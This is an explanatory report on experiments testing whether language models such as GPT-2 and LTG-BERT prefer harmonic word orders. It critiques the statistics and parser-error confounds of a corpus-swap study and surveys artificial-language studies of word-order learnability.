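The baseline was significantly better in all five English conditions but in only one Japanese condition, verb and object. In a footnote, Xu and colleagues report separate tests for the two kinds of model. In English, GPT-2 showed a significant difference in all five conditions and LTG-BERT in four. In Japanese, neither model showed a significant difference in any condition, so the verb and object result is fragile.

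This complicates the claim that models prefer harmony, because the experiment relies on its Japanese half to distinguish that preference from a preference for head-initial order. If a model had both preferences about equally strongly, they would add up in English and cancel out in Japanese, whose altered versions are more head-initial than the original. The perplexity results roughly fit this pattern, so the evidence that the altered order is harder in both languages has to come from the other measures.

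### Pairs that test the changed order

Because perplexity covers every token, Xu and colleagues also tested the changed order directly with minimal pairs. They gave each model two versions of unseen Wikipedia sentences that contained the correlation pair, one in the original order and one in the altered order. The correct version was the one that matched the order in the model's training data.

All the altered models scored well above the 50% that guessing would give, so all of them learned the new order. But the baseline models were significantly more accurate in all ten conditions. In some cases an altered model was about as accurate as its baseline, mainly when both were close to a perfect score and had little room to differ. GPT-2 did better than LTG-BERT throughout.

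These are the strongest results in the study because they concern the rule the researchers changed and go the same way in English and Japanese. A simple preference for prepositions, or for head-initial order in general, would have given altered Japanese an advantage.

### Other parts of the grammar

The third measure tests whether changing one rule makes unrelated rules harder to learn. It uses BLiMP, a set of English minimal pairs covering 67 kinds of grammatical contrast in 12 categories, and JBLiMP, a Japanese counterpart with nine categories. Xu and colleagues also ran the swapping program on the test sentences, so that they matched the word order each model was trained on.

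For example, the pair "the author of the books is tired" and "the author of the books are tired" becomes "the of the books author is tired" and "the of the books author are tired" in the noun–genitive version of English. The mistake is still in the agreement between "author" and the verb, which doesn't depend on where genitives go.

The altered models were, on average, slightly less accurate than the baseline. The baseline was significantly better in six conditions, or four after the correction. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that an unnatural change to one part of a grammar can make other parts harder to learn.

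That may be right, but moving words can also make a particular test easier or harder for reasons unrelated to harmony. In the example above, the swap puts "author" next to "is", which should help. In the verb–object version, objects come between subjects and verbs, and Ravfogel and colleagues had already found that a network makes more agreement errors in that order. An average over 12 categories mixes these effects.

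The English test was also small. Xu and colleagues drew five examples of each contrast, for a total of 335 pairs, or about 28 per category, so a single pair can change a model's score in a category by three or four percentage points.

### How many independent results are there?

All of these comparisons use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It works on pairs of scores, here one from an altered model and one from a baseline model:

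1. Subtract one score from the other in each pair.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring whether they are positive or negative.
3. Add up the ranks of the positive differences and, separately, those of the negative ones.
4. Work out how often the two sums would be at least this unequal if each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative.

The result of step 4 is the p-value. The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent.

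For perplexity and for the changed-order pairs, Xu and colleagues entered 72 pairs of scores per condition, from two kinds of model, three seeds and 12 epochs. These pairs are not independent, because they come from only six pairs of training runs, each scored after every epoch. A model after epoch 7 is the model from epoch 6 with one more pass through the text, so a run that gets ahead because of favourable random starting weights will probably still be ahead an epoch later.

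Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) defines it as treating observations as independent when they are not, and lists measurements correlated in time as one cause. Lazic found clear cases in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected cases in another 36%.

Without the repeated epochs, each condition has six pairs of runs. GraphPad's *Why can't the Wilcoxon matched pair test ever report a P value* explains the consequence with coins. If word order made no difference, the winner of each pair would be a coin flip, and the most extreme result possible is that all the flips come out the same way. For six pairs, the chance of six heads or six tails is

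2 × (1/2)⁶ = 2/64 ≈ 0.031.

No result from six pairs, however lopsided, can give a smaller two-sided p-value. The limit falls quickly as the number of pairs rises.

| Independent pairs | Smallest possible two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 12 | 0.0005 |
| 41 | 0.0000000000009 |

Xu and colleagues report p-values below one in a trillion for eight of the ten changed-order conditions. A p-value that small requires at least 41 independent pairs, and they had six. With six pairs, a condition could pass the 0.05 threshold if the baseline did better in every pair, but it could not pass the corrected threshold of 0.0017. Six seeds for each kind of model, instead of three, would have made that possible. Separate tests of GPT-2 and LTG-BERT have only three independent pairs each, so the footnote's significant results for English depend on counting epochs as separate pairs.

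The English grammar tests use 864 pairs of scores per condition, because each model contributes a score for every category at every epoch.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning in language models, handles repeated measurements more carefully than the word-order experiment. It treats the training seed as the unit of analysis and averages the checkpoints within each seed and phase of training before comparing phases. Applied to the word-order experiment, this approach would give one average per run and six pairs per condition.

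The pooled test could also hide differences in the Japanese perplexity results. If the altered GPT-2 models had lower perplexity in early epochs and higher perplexity in later ones, pooling the epochs would partly cancel out these differences. This could explain why the footnote reports no significant difference for Japanese GPT-2, even though the altered models ended up with higher perplexity.

Still, the baseline came out ahead in all ten changed-order conditions, which is some evidence that the differences are not accidents of the seeds. It is weaker evidence than ten separate experiments would provide, because the five conditions in each language share the same baseline runs. If those few runs happened to go unusually well, all five comparisons would shift in the baseline's favor. The results are good evidence about the direction of the effect in these models, but the p-values can't be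 used to judge how certain it is.

### Slower learning or a lower ceiling?

A model can do worse on an altered language in different ways. The accuracies below are invented to show why the difference matters.

| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 86% | 91% | 95% | 97% |
| Slow learner | 70% | 79% | 87% | 94% | 97% |
| Learner with a low ceiling | 78% | 84% | 88% | 88% | 88% |

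The slow learner takes longer than the baseline but reaches the same score. The learner with a low ceiling stops improving at epoch 4, sooner than the other two, and ends with a worse score. Both are behind the baseline for most of training, so a test that pools all the epochs could find a significant difference in both cases, but it can't distinguish slow learning from a low ceiling.

Xu and colleagues' descriptions of learning speed are hard to reconcile. They write in the abstract that models learn the implausible languages more slowly but eventually perform about as well on some metrics. In the results for the changed-order pairs, they write that models often seem to converge faster on the altered languages, but in the discussion, that the learning curves for the altered versions lag behind for every language and every model.

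The last two descriptions are compatible if "lag behind" means being less accurate at the same epoch, which is true of the learner with a low maximum accuracy. But that isn't slower learning in the ordinary sense. The Japanese perplexity curves for GPT-2 fit the abstract even less well, since those models started ahead and finished behind.

A direct measure of learning speed would be the amount of text a model needs to reach a fixed score. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) counted the training tokens a model needed to reach a set level of competence at skills such as getting out of check in chess. Another option is to report final loss separately from the area under the learning curve, which reflects the whole course of training. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) does this, but with only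 one run per language. Xu and colleagues plotted full learning curves but did not test either quantity on its own.

The evidence on final performance is mixed. GPT-2 finished with higher perplexity on the altered languages, while LTG-BERT showed a slight difference in English and almost none in Japanese. Xu and colleagues state in the discussion that final perplexities mostly do not differ significantly, but the published paper has no test of final perplexity alone.

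Their 2025 preprint did include a significance test, which used one score per run. Only English verb and object showed a significant difference, with a p-value of 0.03. That is the lowest value six pairs can give, so the baseline must have done better in all six. The next lowest possible value is 0.06, so in each of the other nine conditions at least one altered model did as well as its baseline or better. Xu and colleagues changed some details between the versions, so the preprint's figures may not apply exactly to the later one. A test that reaches significance only when the same side does better in all six pairs can easily miss a real difference, so the nonsignificant results don't show that the altered models did as well as their baselines.

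The safest description is that the altered models were usually less accurate on the changed order after the same amount of training. Training stopped at epoch 12 for every model, so it is unknown how much of that gap would close with more training.

### Could the models learn the altered languages at all?

Every model trained on a rewritten language learned the new word order. Most other grammatical contrasts were about as easy as in the original language, and perplexity rose only a little. This is expected if the rewritten languages are rare but not impossible, since children learn Persian, which also breaks some of Greenberg's correlations. These results can't support the claim that a word order is rare because no learner could acquire it.

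*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that a model's success in learning some impossible languages counts against it as a model of human learning, even if it has difficulty learning others. Success with implausible languages does not count against it, because people can learn them too.

All three measures test how well a model predicts existing sentences, and none requires it to generate text. In *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?*, Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026) trained GPT-2-style models on impossible versions of English. The models' accuracy on BLiMP declined only gradually, but they produced far fewer good sentences at longer lengths. Implausible word orders, where the existing measures show only small differences, might cause similar problems, but Xu and colleagues did not test generation.

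Model size may also matter. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models had smaller perplexity gaps on most of the impossible languages tested. But the larger models had already learned ordinary language before they saw the altered text, and none of the alterations targeted a single correlation pair.

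## Could errors in the rewriting explain the difference?

Errors could explain part of the difference, and nobody seems to have run the experiments that would show how much. The altered corpora contain misplaced words that the baseline corpora lack, so a model might do worse on them even if it had no preference about word order. Xu and colleagues concede that noise may account for their findings "partially or entirely". Their measured error rates allow a rough estimate of the effect.

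### How much could errors cost?

Suppose that in the adposition version of English the program leaves 20% of adpositions in front of their nouns, at random. A model that has learned the rule perfectly still can't tell which phrases the program missed. The best it can do is give the swapped order a probability of 80% and the unswapped order 20%. Its average extra surprisal per adposition is then the entropy of the error rate e:

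H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

For e = 0.2, this is 0.72 bits. With one adposition for every 20 words, errors add 0.72 ÷ 20 = 0.036 bits per word. This multiplies perplexity by 2^0.036, an increase of about 2.5%, so a perplexity of 40 would become 41. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates and adposition frequencies, all chosen for illustration.

| Share left unswapped | One instance per 50 words | One per 20 words | One per 10 words |
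|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| 40% | 1.4% | 3.4% | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues plot their perplexity gaps as curves and describe the gaps as small, so any comparison is rough. Under these assumptions, errors alone could produce a gap of a few percent, but not one of 10% or more.

The real errors differ from those assumed here, and some of the differences raise the estimate while others lower it. Many of the errors are probably misplacements rather than omissions, because omissions lower only recall, and in English recall is close to precision for every pair. Misplacements are harder to predict than omissions because a word can go in several wrong places. If each error put the adposition in one of four wrong positions with equal probability, the errors would add another 0.2 × log₂ 4 = 0.4 bits per adposition, for a total of 1.12 bits, and perplexity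 would rise by 4.0%.

On the other hand, many errors are consistent. For example, the program mishandles sentences like "we dance and play tag" in the same way every time. A model can learn a consistent mistake as if it were a rule of the language, and the mistake then barely hurts the model's performance.

In principle, a model could learn all the errors. Clark, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Linguistic Pressure for Uniform Information Density in Word Order*, point out that a deterministic rewrite can't raise the entropy of a language. Each original sentence has exactly one rewritten form, so two sentences may merge but none can split. An ideal predictor would therefore predict the altered text at least as well overall, errors included. It would lose 0.72 bits on an adposition and recover them elsewhere, because an unswapped adposition would be a clue that the sentence is of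 a kind the parser gets wrong. A small model trained on 100 million words can't be expected to recover much of this loss.

Clark and colleagues conclude that when deterministically rewritten text is harder for models than real text, the cause is the models' own inductive bias. That is correct, but the term is broad enough to include trouble predicting a parser's mistakes, which is unrelated to harmony.

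### Why the changed-order test may favour the baseline

Errors could also affect the minimal pairs that test the changed order, which gave the strongest results. Both kinds of model are tested on the same sentences, but the correct answer for one is wrong for the other.

| Model | Correct sentence | Incorrect sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | human original | program's output |
| Altered | program's output | human original |

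The baseline model's correct sentence is always one that a person wrote, while the altered model's correct sentence is produced by the program and may be garbled. A rewriting error therefore makes the test easier for the baseline model, because its incorrect option gets worse, and harder for the altered model.

Suppose both models have learned their word orders equally well and score 97% on correctly built pairs. If the program garbles the rewritten sentence in 20% of the altered model's pairs, and the model chooses that sentence only 80% of the time in those pairs, its overall score falls to 93.6%. The baseline model still scores 97%, so the rewriting errors would look like a learning difference of more than three percentage points.

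Errors in the training text have a similar effect. If the program left 20% of adpositions unswapped, the altered model would see the correct order four times as often as the incorrect one, and so would prefer it by log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A baseline model that saw one exception in a thousand would prefer the usual order by about 10 bits. Chance differences in the surprisal of nearby words can outweigh a 2-bit preference much more easily than a 10-bit one.

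Two things limit the problem. If the program swapped nothing in a sentence, the original and rewritten versions would be identical, so the pair can't be in the test. The same program also produced the training text, so if it makes a mistake consistently, the altered model has learned that pattern too. Inconsistent mistakes still bias the test, and Xu and colleagues didn't measure how common they are.

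English auxiliaries are the best evidence that errors aren't the whole explanation. The program swapped them almost perfectly, but the baseline models still did better on the changed order and had lower perplexity. With an error rate of 5% and one auxiliary per 50 words, the effect of errors would be only 0.4%, according to the table above. Unless the 40 checked sentences had unusually few errors, something else probably made this version harder to learn. The cause may not be harmony, because the swap also moves "is" to the end of a verb phrase that may be very long.

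### How good are the defences?

Xu and colleagues defend their interpretation by noting that final perplexities mostly don't differ significantly. If errors in the rewriting did serious damage, it should still be there at the end of training.

This is weaker evidence against rewriting errors than it seems, because a test on so few training runs could easily miss a 2% or 3% increase in perplexity. Errors may also slow learning without raising the final perplexity much, since a model needs more examples to learn a rule that has exceptions. If the final perplexities really are equal, that weakens the case for a harmony bias as much as the case for errors. Either one could still explain the remaining difference in the course of learning.

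The other defence is that the versions with more errors weren't consistently harder to predict. The verb–object versions had the worst ratings and the highest perplexity, as we would expect if noise explained the difference, but the pattern doesn't hold for the other pairs. The copula versions had by far the lowest precision and recall, yet they weren't the hardest to predict.

However, copulas are a weak test of the noise explanation, because they are rare and most of their errors are near misses that a model could learn. By the table above, even a 40% error rate would have an effect of only 1.4% at one copula per 50 words, less than the 2.5% estimated for adpositions. So even if the noise explanation were right, we would not expect copulas to be the hardest. The auxiliary result is a better argument for Xu and colleagues than either of the two they give.

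### What else does a swap change?

Even a perfect swap changes more than harmony, because it can make a sentence ambiguous. With the object first, "the man saw the dog" becomes "the man the dog saw", which in ordinary English means "the man whom the dog saw". After these five words, the sentence could be complete or another verb could follow. Japanese avoids this problem by marking objects with *o*, but English nouns have no such marker. In the study by Ravfogel and colleagues, adding case suffixes to English nouns made it significantly easier for the network to predict agreement, whatever the word order. Some of the difficulty of object-first English may therefore come from the lack of case marking.

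Ambiguity does not always raise perplexity, because losing distinctions can make a language easier to predict. Clark and colleagues tested a version of each language in which every sentence listed its words from most to least frequent. This ordering destroys the grammar and makes any two sentences with the same words identical. The models' average surprisal on these lists was close to, or lower than, their average surprisal on the real language.

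Punctuation is missing from the baseline corpora too, but its absence may do more harm in the altered ones. Without commas, "she left Rome, Paris and Berlin" begins "she left rome paris" in both versions of English. In the baseline, "she left Rome for Paris" differs from it at the fourth word. With postpositions, that sentence becomes "she left rome paris for", which doesn't differ until the fifth word. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of removing punctuation only on the original word order, so their test could not show whether it does more harm in the altered corpora.

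In Japanese, measuring perplexity per character corrects for the changed number of tokens, but the model still learns from different tokens. Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, showed that token boundaries can matter a great deal by shuffling text in ten European languages, either by whole words or by pieces of words. Shuffling the pieces raised surprisal more, especially in languages such as Finnish, whose words tend to have more pieces. Clark and colleagues reduced the problem by using one tokenizer for all versions of a language, training it on samples from every version, and not letting tokens cross word boundaries.

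Swaps also change where in a sentence information arrives. Clark and colleagues illustrate this with a language of four equally likely strings: aw, ax, by and bz. Each letter carries one bit of surprisal. Reversing the strings gives wa, xa, yb and zb. The first letter now carries two bits and the second carries none, because the first fully predicts it. The total surprisal is the same but less evenly spread. Similarly, "from" helps a reader predict that a month or a place will follow. With postpositions, "July" comes first and is harder to predict, and "from" is then easy to guess. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring how evenly their altered corpora spread information, but have not done so.

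### What does editing cost by itself?

Two earlier experiments included versions of a language that researchers had edited while keeping its basic word order, and in both, models did worse on the edited versions. Clark and colleagues parsed text in ten languages and rebuilt every sentence with a fixed grammar that imitated the language's real order as closely as possible. In all ten, models trained on the rebuilt text had higher surprisal than models trained on the real text.

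The imitation is cruder than a single swap because it gives every grammatical relation one fixed direction. English adverbs, for example, can come before or after the verb, but the imitation allows only one of these positions. The difficulty it adds therefore can't simply be subtracted from the gaps that Xu and colleagues found. The imitation does show that rewritten text can be harder for a model even if the rewriting wasn't meant to break any correlation.

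Parser errors can't fully explain the difference. Ravfogel and colleagues used hand-made parses, and their network still did worse on English rebuilt in subject–verb–object order than on unchanged English. Its accuracy at telling whether the object was singular or plural fell from 90.0% to 87.3%, and the share of objects it detected fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. Its accuracy on subjects barely changed. The rebuilding kept the order of subject, verb and object but moved other words around them, so the result was not quite English. For example, "the broker took them out for lunch frequently" became "the broker took out frequently them for lunch".

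The best way to control for the effects of editing is to edit both sides of the comparison. Hahn and colleagues did this by extracting a simple grammar from each language's real word order, using it to rebuild the text, and comparing the result with 50 versions rebuilt with random grammars of the same form. The random grammars had no correlations between their orders. For 80% of the languages, the real grammar produced significantly more predictable text than the random ones. This is good evidence that a preference for real word orders can remain when both sides are edited, but the random grammars changed many orders at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of harmony.

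Xu and colleagues have no equivalent comparison, because none of their reordered corpora is harmonic. Their paper cites a similar objection that the linguist Tim Hunter made to earlier work on impossible languages.

### Which controls would separate harmony from editing?

The most direct control is to swap two pairs together. English with postpositions and objects before verbs is edited more than English with only one of these changes, but its verbs and adpositions still match because both follow their objects. The difficulty scores below are invented. In the middle column, errors add two units for each swap. The last column adds another three when verbs and adpositions don't match.

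| Version of English | Errors only | Errors and a harmony bias |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0 | 0 |
| Objects first | 2 | 5 |
| Postpositions | 2 | 5 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

If errors alone explain the difference, the version with both swaps should be the hardest to learn. If models prefer harmony strongly enough, the second swap should make the language easier to learn despite the extra errors. Even with a weaker preference, both swaps together would add less difficulty than the sum of what each adds alone. A preference for one head direction would not produce this pattern, because its effects would add up just as those of errors do. The comparison would therefore work within a single language, without needing Japanese to balance English.

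A version with all five pairs flipped would have more errors than most of the single-pair versions, so if models learned it better, errors could not be the reason. If they learned it worse, it would be hard to tell whether errors were the reason.

As another control, researchers could misplace adpositions in the ordinary English baseline as often as the program does, and ideally in the same sentences. Both corpora would then contain a rule with equally many exceptions, so the number of errors could not explain any remaining gap. Misplacing adpositions at random would be easier but a poorer match, because many of the program's mistakes follow a pattern.

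A round trip would swap the adpositions and then swap them back. This would restore the original sentence if both passes were correct, but if not, some errors would remain in text that otherwise has normal word order. If both passes used the same parse, the second could undo the first, including its mistakes. Parsing the altered text again instead would introduce too many mistakes, because a parser trained on ordinary English would do much worse on it. Using two different parsers on the original text, one for each direction, might be a reasonable compromise.

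Correcting the parses by hand would prevent most of the errors, but it isn't practical for 100 million words. A few thousand hand-parsed sentences would be enough for a test set and would remove most of the bias from the changed-order test. This is probably the easiest improvement to make.

Researchers can also avoid reordering the training text. In *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) removed the evidence for a word order and then tested which order the models preferred. They studied the order of modifiers in phrases like "two fluffy dogs", so they broke up every noun phrase with more than one modifier. The models could still learn each modifier from phrases where it was the only one. This method would be harder to use with adpositions, because almost every phrase that contains one shows whether it comes before or after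 its noun phrase.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run any of these controls on the single-pair swap or repeated the swap in a third language. Xu and colleagues call for tests on more verb-object and object-verb languages, and on languages such as German that mix the two orders. They expect these tests to need linguists who are native speakers, because each language needs its own rules for difficult cases, such as the particle *wa* in Japanese.

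The newer studies in several languages test something else. Mayer Martins and colleagues rearranged all sentences of the same length in the same way. This needs no parser, so it makes no parsing errors, but it can't single out the order of adpositions or of any other pair. Arzt and colleagues avoided parsing errors by generating sentences from grammars, which let them control each order separately, but the text has no meaning.

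## Do artificial languages show the same preference?

Transformers, the family of models that includes GPT-2 and LTG-BERT, mostly don't show the same preference in artificial languages. Researchers can avoid parser errors by generating a set of languages from one grammar, with a switch for each word order. On these languages, transformers usually do best with head-final orders, whether or not those orders are consistent with each other. Some older kinds of model match the world's languages better, but it isn't clear that a preference for harmony is the reason.

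### One grammar, many word orders

A grammar of this kind is a list of rules, such as "a sentence is a subject followed by a verb phrase", each with a probability. A program builds a sentence by choosing rules at random until only words are left. A switch reverses the order within one rule or a few related rules. *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?* (El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe, 2026) illustrates the idea with two versions of "Kim said that John touched Lisa". This report adds the middle row below as a step between them. The particles *ga* and *o* mark subjects and objects, as in Japanese.

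| Setting | Sentence |
|---|---|
| English-like | Kim ga said that John ga touch Lisa o |
| Objects before verbs | Kim ga that John ga Lisa o touch said |
| Objects before verbs, "that" after its clause (Japanese-like) | Kim ga John ga Lisa o touch that said |

The first switch moves "Lisa o" in front of "touch". It also moves the whole clause beginning with "that" in front of "said", because the clause is the object of "said". The second switch moves "that" to the end of its clause. The middle row is non-harmonic because its verbs follow their objects but "that" still comes before its clause.

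Because the program builds every sentence itself, it needs no parser. The method also includes a control that corpus rewriting has so far lacked, a version in which two pairs change together. But the sentences are less realistic than those in a rewritten corpus, because the grammars have few constructions and the program picks words at random, so "eat" is no more likely to have "sushi" as its object than "gravel".

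Most later studies build on *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages*, in which White and Cotterell used six switches to produce 2⁶ = 64 languages. The switches set the order of these pairs:

- subject and verb phrase
- verb and object
- complementizer (a word like "that") and clause
- adposition and noun phrase
- adjective and noun
- relative clause and noun.

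White and Cotterell generated 100,000 sentences from invented words such as "povify" and "fusbenders" and wrote each one in all 64 word orders. They divided the sentences into ten sets and trained a new transformer and a new LSTM on each set in each order. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, whereas a transformer has direct access to every earlier word.

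Their analysis separates a preference for harmony from a preference for one head direction. In simplified form, for two switches,

perplexity = sentence difficulty + a·x + b·y + c·x·y.

Here x and y are +1 for a head-initial setting and −1 for a head-final one, so a and b measure preferences for a head direction. The product x·y is +1 if the two settings agree and −1 if they don't, so a negative c means a model does better when they agree. Six switches give 15 pairs.

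For LSTMs, every coefficient was small, and perplexity was about the same on all 64 languages. Transformers did better with the head-final setting of every switch but had no general preference for harmony. They did worse when the verb–object switch agreed with the complementizer switch or the relative-clause switch, the reverse of two of Dryer's correlations. They did not do much better when the adposition switch agreed with any other switch, although adpositions have the best-supported correlation. They did about as well on object–verb–subject order (OVS), which is very rare, as on SOV, the most common order.

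### Scoring the fit with real languages

Kuribayashi, Ueda and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Word Order Universals from Cognitively-Motivated Language Models*, looked for the kind of model whose preferences come closest to the real distribution of word orders. Their measure, which later papers call the typological alignment score, is a correlation across languages:

alignment = r(frequency, −perplexity).

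Frequency is the share of the world's languages with a given combination of orders, which Kuribayashi and colleagues estimated from 1,616 languages in the World Atlas of Language Structures. The letter r is Pearson's correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. Lower perplexity is better, so the minus sign makes the score positive when a model does better on common word orders.

The table below applies the score to the four combinations of verb and adposition order, using Dryer's counts from the atlas and invented perplexities for two models.

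| | Share of languages | Perplexity, model that prefers harmony | Perplexity, model that prefers head-final orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OV with postpositions | 48.0% | 40 | 40 |
| VO with prepositions | 46.3% | 40 | 42 |
| VO with postpositions | 4.3% | 42 | 41 |
| OV with prepositions | 1.4% | 42 | 41 |
| Alignment score | | 1.00 | 0.03 |

In this small example, the score distinguishes the two preferences. With a full set of languages it is harder to interpret, because it also depends on where the subject goes. SOV languages are far more common than OVS languages, so a model that processes early subjects more easily would get a good score even if it had no preference for harmony. Kuribayashi and colleagues therefore calculated a second, "local" score by computing the correlation separately within the SOV, SVO, OVS and VOS languages and averaging the four results. The local score is a better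 guide to harmony because it doesn't depend on how common the four basic orders are.

They tested 23 types of model on White and Cotterell's languages, with slightly different switches. Some were ordinary language models. Others were trained on correct parse trees and also predicted the steps of building one. Among these, top-down models open a phrase before reaching its first word, while left-corner models wait until they have the first part of the phrase. The left-corner strategy should resemble human parsing more closely because both have difficulty with clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses, which are typical of non-harmonic languages.

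Most models scored above chance. Left-corner models generally did better than top-down and ordinary models, and the benefit of the left-corner strategy was significant for both scores in a regression. Models with tighter memory limits also tended to fit better, but that effect was significant only when the researchers left out one family of parsing models. Kuribayashi and colleagues caution that their version of the left-corner strategy may itself favour head-final orders.

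No model reproduced how often the basic orders occur in human languages. OVS languages were too easy for the models and SVO languages too hard, so the overall scores were consistently lower than the local ones. Transformers again leaned towards head-final orders and LSTMs towards head-initial ones. White and Cotterell's case markers always followed the noun, like postpositions, which might have given head-final languages an advantage. Kuribayashi and colleagues varied whether the marker came before or after the noun, and the transformers still leaned towards head-final orders.

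The ranking of models may depend on the training settings. Ning, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effect of Hyperparameters in Language Modeling for Computational Linguistics*, repeated this study and two others with different settings. Across the three studies, modest changes altered some of the conclusions and even reversed model rankings.

### Training on short sentences, testing on long ones

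White and Cotterell's grammar treats the verb and object as a unit, so the subject can't come between them. That rules out verb–subject–object order (VSO), which Welsh has, and object–subject–verb order (OSV). El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe included both orders in *GCG-Based Artificial Languages for Evaluating Inductive Biases of Neural Language Models* (2025) by switching to a categorial grammar, in which each word's category specifies what it combines with and on which side. English "met" has the category (S\NP)/NP, which means it combines with a noun phrase on its right, then another on its left, to form a sentence. Reversing the second slash puts the object on the left.

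The resulting 96 languages covered all six orders of subject, object and verb, with 16 combinations of the other switches for each order. On these languages, transformers showed a clearer preference for subjects before verbs than in the earlier studies, so the outcome depends partly on the details of the grammar.

The new languages are also less closely matched than White and Cotterell's 64, which contain the same sentences in different orders. El-Naggar and colleagues worked out the valid patterns of word categories separately for each language, so some of their languages might be harder to predict than others, even for an ideal model.

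In *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?*, El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2025) trained models on 80,000 sentences of three to eight words and tested them on sentences of up to 20. They reasoned that a learner should be able to extend a grammar to sentences longer than any it has seen. The models were a transformer, an LSTM and a simple recurrent network (RNN), which has the most limited memory of the three.

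The curriculum study repeated the experiment with the training sentences in order of length, a crude imitation of how children with limited memory may take in simple sentences first. Models began with three-word sentences, then four-word sentences, and so on up to eight, with 5% of the text in each stage coming from each earlier length. The table gives the alignment scores from both studies. El-Naggar and colleagues leave out the minus sign and multiply by 100, so what they report as −43.1 appears here as 0.43.

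| Model | Words per test sentence | Random order | Short sentences first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 3–8 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Transformer | 9–10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Transformer | 11–20 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| LSTM | 3–8 | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| LSTM | 9–10 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| LSTM | 11–20 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| RNN | 3–8 | −0.13 | −0.14 |
| RNN | 9–10 | 0.17 | −0.21 |
| RNN | 11–20 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

With training in random order, all three models scored above zero on the longer sentences, and the RNN scored highest. El-Naggar and colleagues conclude that common word orders make it easier to generalise to longer sentences. The relationship is moderate at best, since a correlation of 0.43 accounts for about 18% of the variation in perplexity between languages, and the transformer's 0.19 for less than 4%.

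Much of the RNN's score may also be unrelated to harmony. On the longest sentences, its average perplexity was between 91.8 and 94.6 for the three orders with the subject before the verb (SOV, SVO and OSV), and between 109.0 and 118.0 for the other three. Each average weights all combinations of the other switches equally, so it can't reflect whether adpositions match the verb. Yet the six averages on their own have an alignment score of about 0.66, so a single score for all 96 languages doesn't show how much of the fit, if any, comes from harmony.

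Starting with short sentences lowered the score in all nine comparisons, though by only about 0.01 in three of them. The scores on the longest sentences stayed positive. El-Naggar and colleagues suggest that, if training on short sentences first resembles the way children learn, the earlier studies overstated how well models match the world's languages, or that sentence length is too crude a stand-in for what a child takes in at each age.

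### Adding a stack

Kuribayashi and colleagues' parsing models learned from correct trees, so their better fit might come from that extra information rather than from how they parse. *Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages* (El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe, 2026) tested models that learn from words alone but have a built-in stack. A stack returns the most recently stored item first, which suits phrases nested inside other phrases.

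The researchers compared two kinds of stack by adding each to an RNN, an LSTM and a transformer. A superposition stack blends the results of all the actions the model might take into one stack. A nondeterministic stack keeps track of many possible histories separately, which makes it more powerful in theory.

The study used only 32 languages, half SOV and half VOS, because it was also meant to test cross-serial dependencies, which linguists have found only in SOV and VOS languages. In these dependencies, the links between nouns and verbs cross. Swiss German, for example, has sentences with the order "we Hans the house helped paint", where "Hans" goes with "helped" and "the house" with "paint". The study's alignment score uses Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks instead of raw values.

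The RNN with a superposition stack scored between 0.24 and 0.62 on all seven test sets. Transformers, with or without a stack, scored between 0.36 and 0.58 on sentences of nine or ten words. On the four hardest sets, which combined cross-serial dependencies with relative clauses, their scores ranged from −0.19 to −0.62, so they did worse on the more common word orders. In a regression over all the results, superposition stacks significantly improved alignment. Nondeterministic stacks did not, possibly because their results varied more between training runs.

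SOV is much more common than VOS, so a preference for SOV would also raise these scores. But the transformers' poor results are relevant to the corpus-swap experiment, because both models in it were transformers.

### Head-final, not harmonic

The most thorough test of transformers on artificial languages comes from Arzt and colleagues, who combined the six orders of subject, verb and object with five two-way switches, giving 6 × 2⁵ = 192 languages. They gave complement clauses their own switch because in White and Cotterell's grammar these clauses always moved together with noun objects. They also increased the vocabulary from about 1,400 invented words to 50,000, with a few common words and many rare ones, as in real languages. All 192 languages contained the same sentences. For each language, they trained ten GPT-2-style models on 5 MB of text and ten on 10 MB.

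Perplexity rose with the number of head-initial switches, whatever the order of subject, verb and object. If the models preferred consistency, perplexity would have been low for both fully head-final and fully head-initial languages, and higher for those in between. The only sign of such a preference was a slight dip for SVO and SOV languages in which most switches were head-initial, and those settings are inconsistent for SOV languages. The setting with the lowest perplexity for each basic order has no close counterpart among real languages.

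The position of the relative clause had by far the largest effect. Models had lower perplexity on all 16 combinations with the relative clause before the noun than on any of the 16 with it after, and at 5 MB the switch changed perplexity by 4 to 7 points. In contrast, about four out of five real languages put the noun first. The other switches had smaller effects, all statistically significant. Switches that moved whole clauses had larger effects than those that moved adpositions or adjectives.

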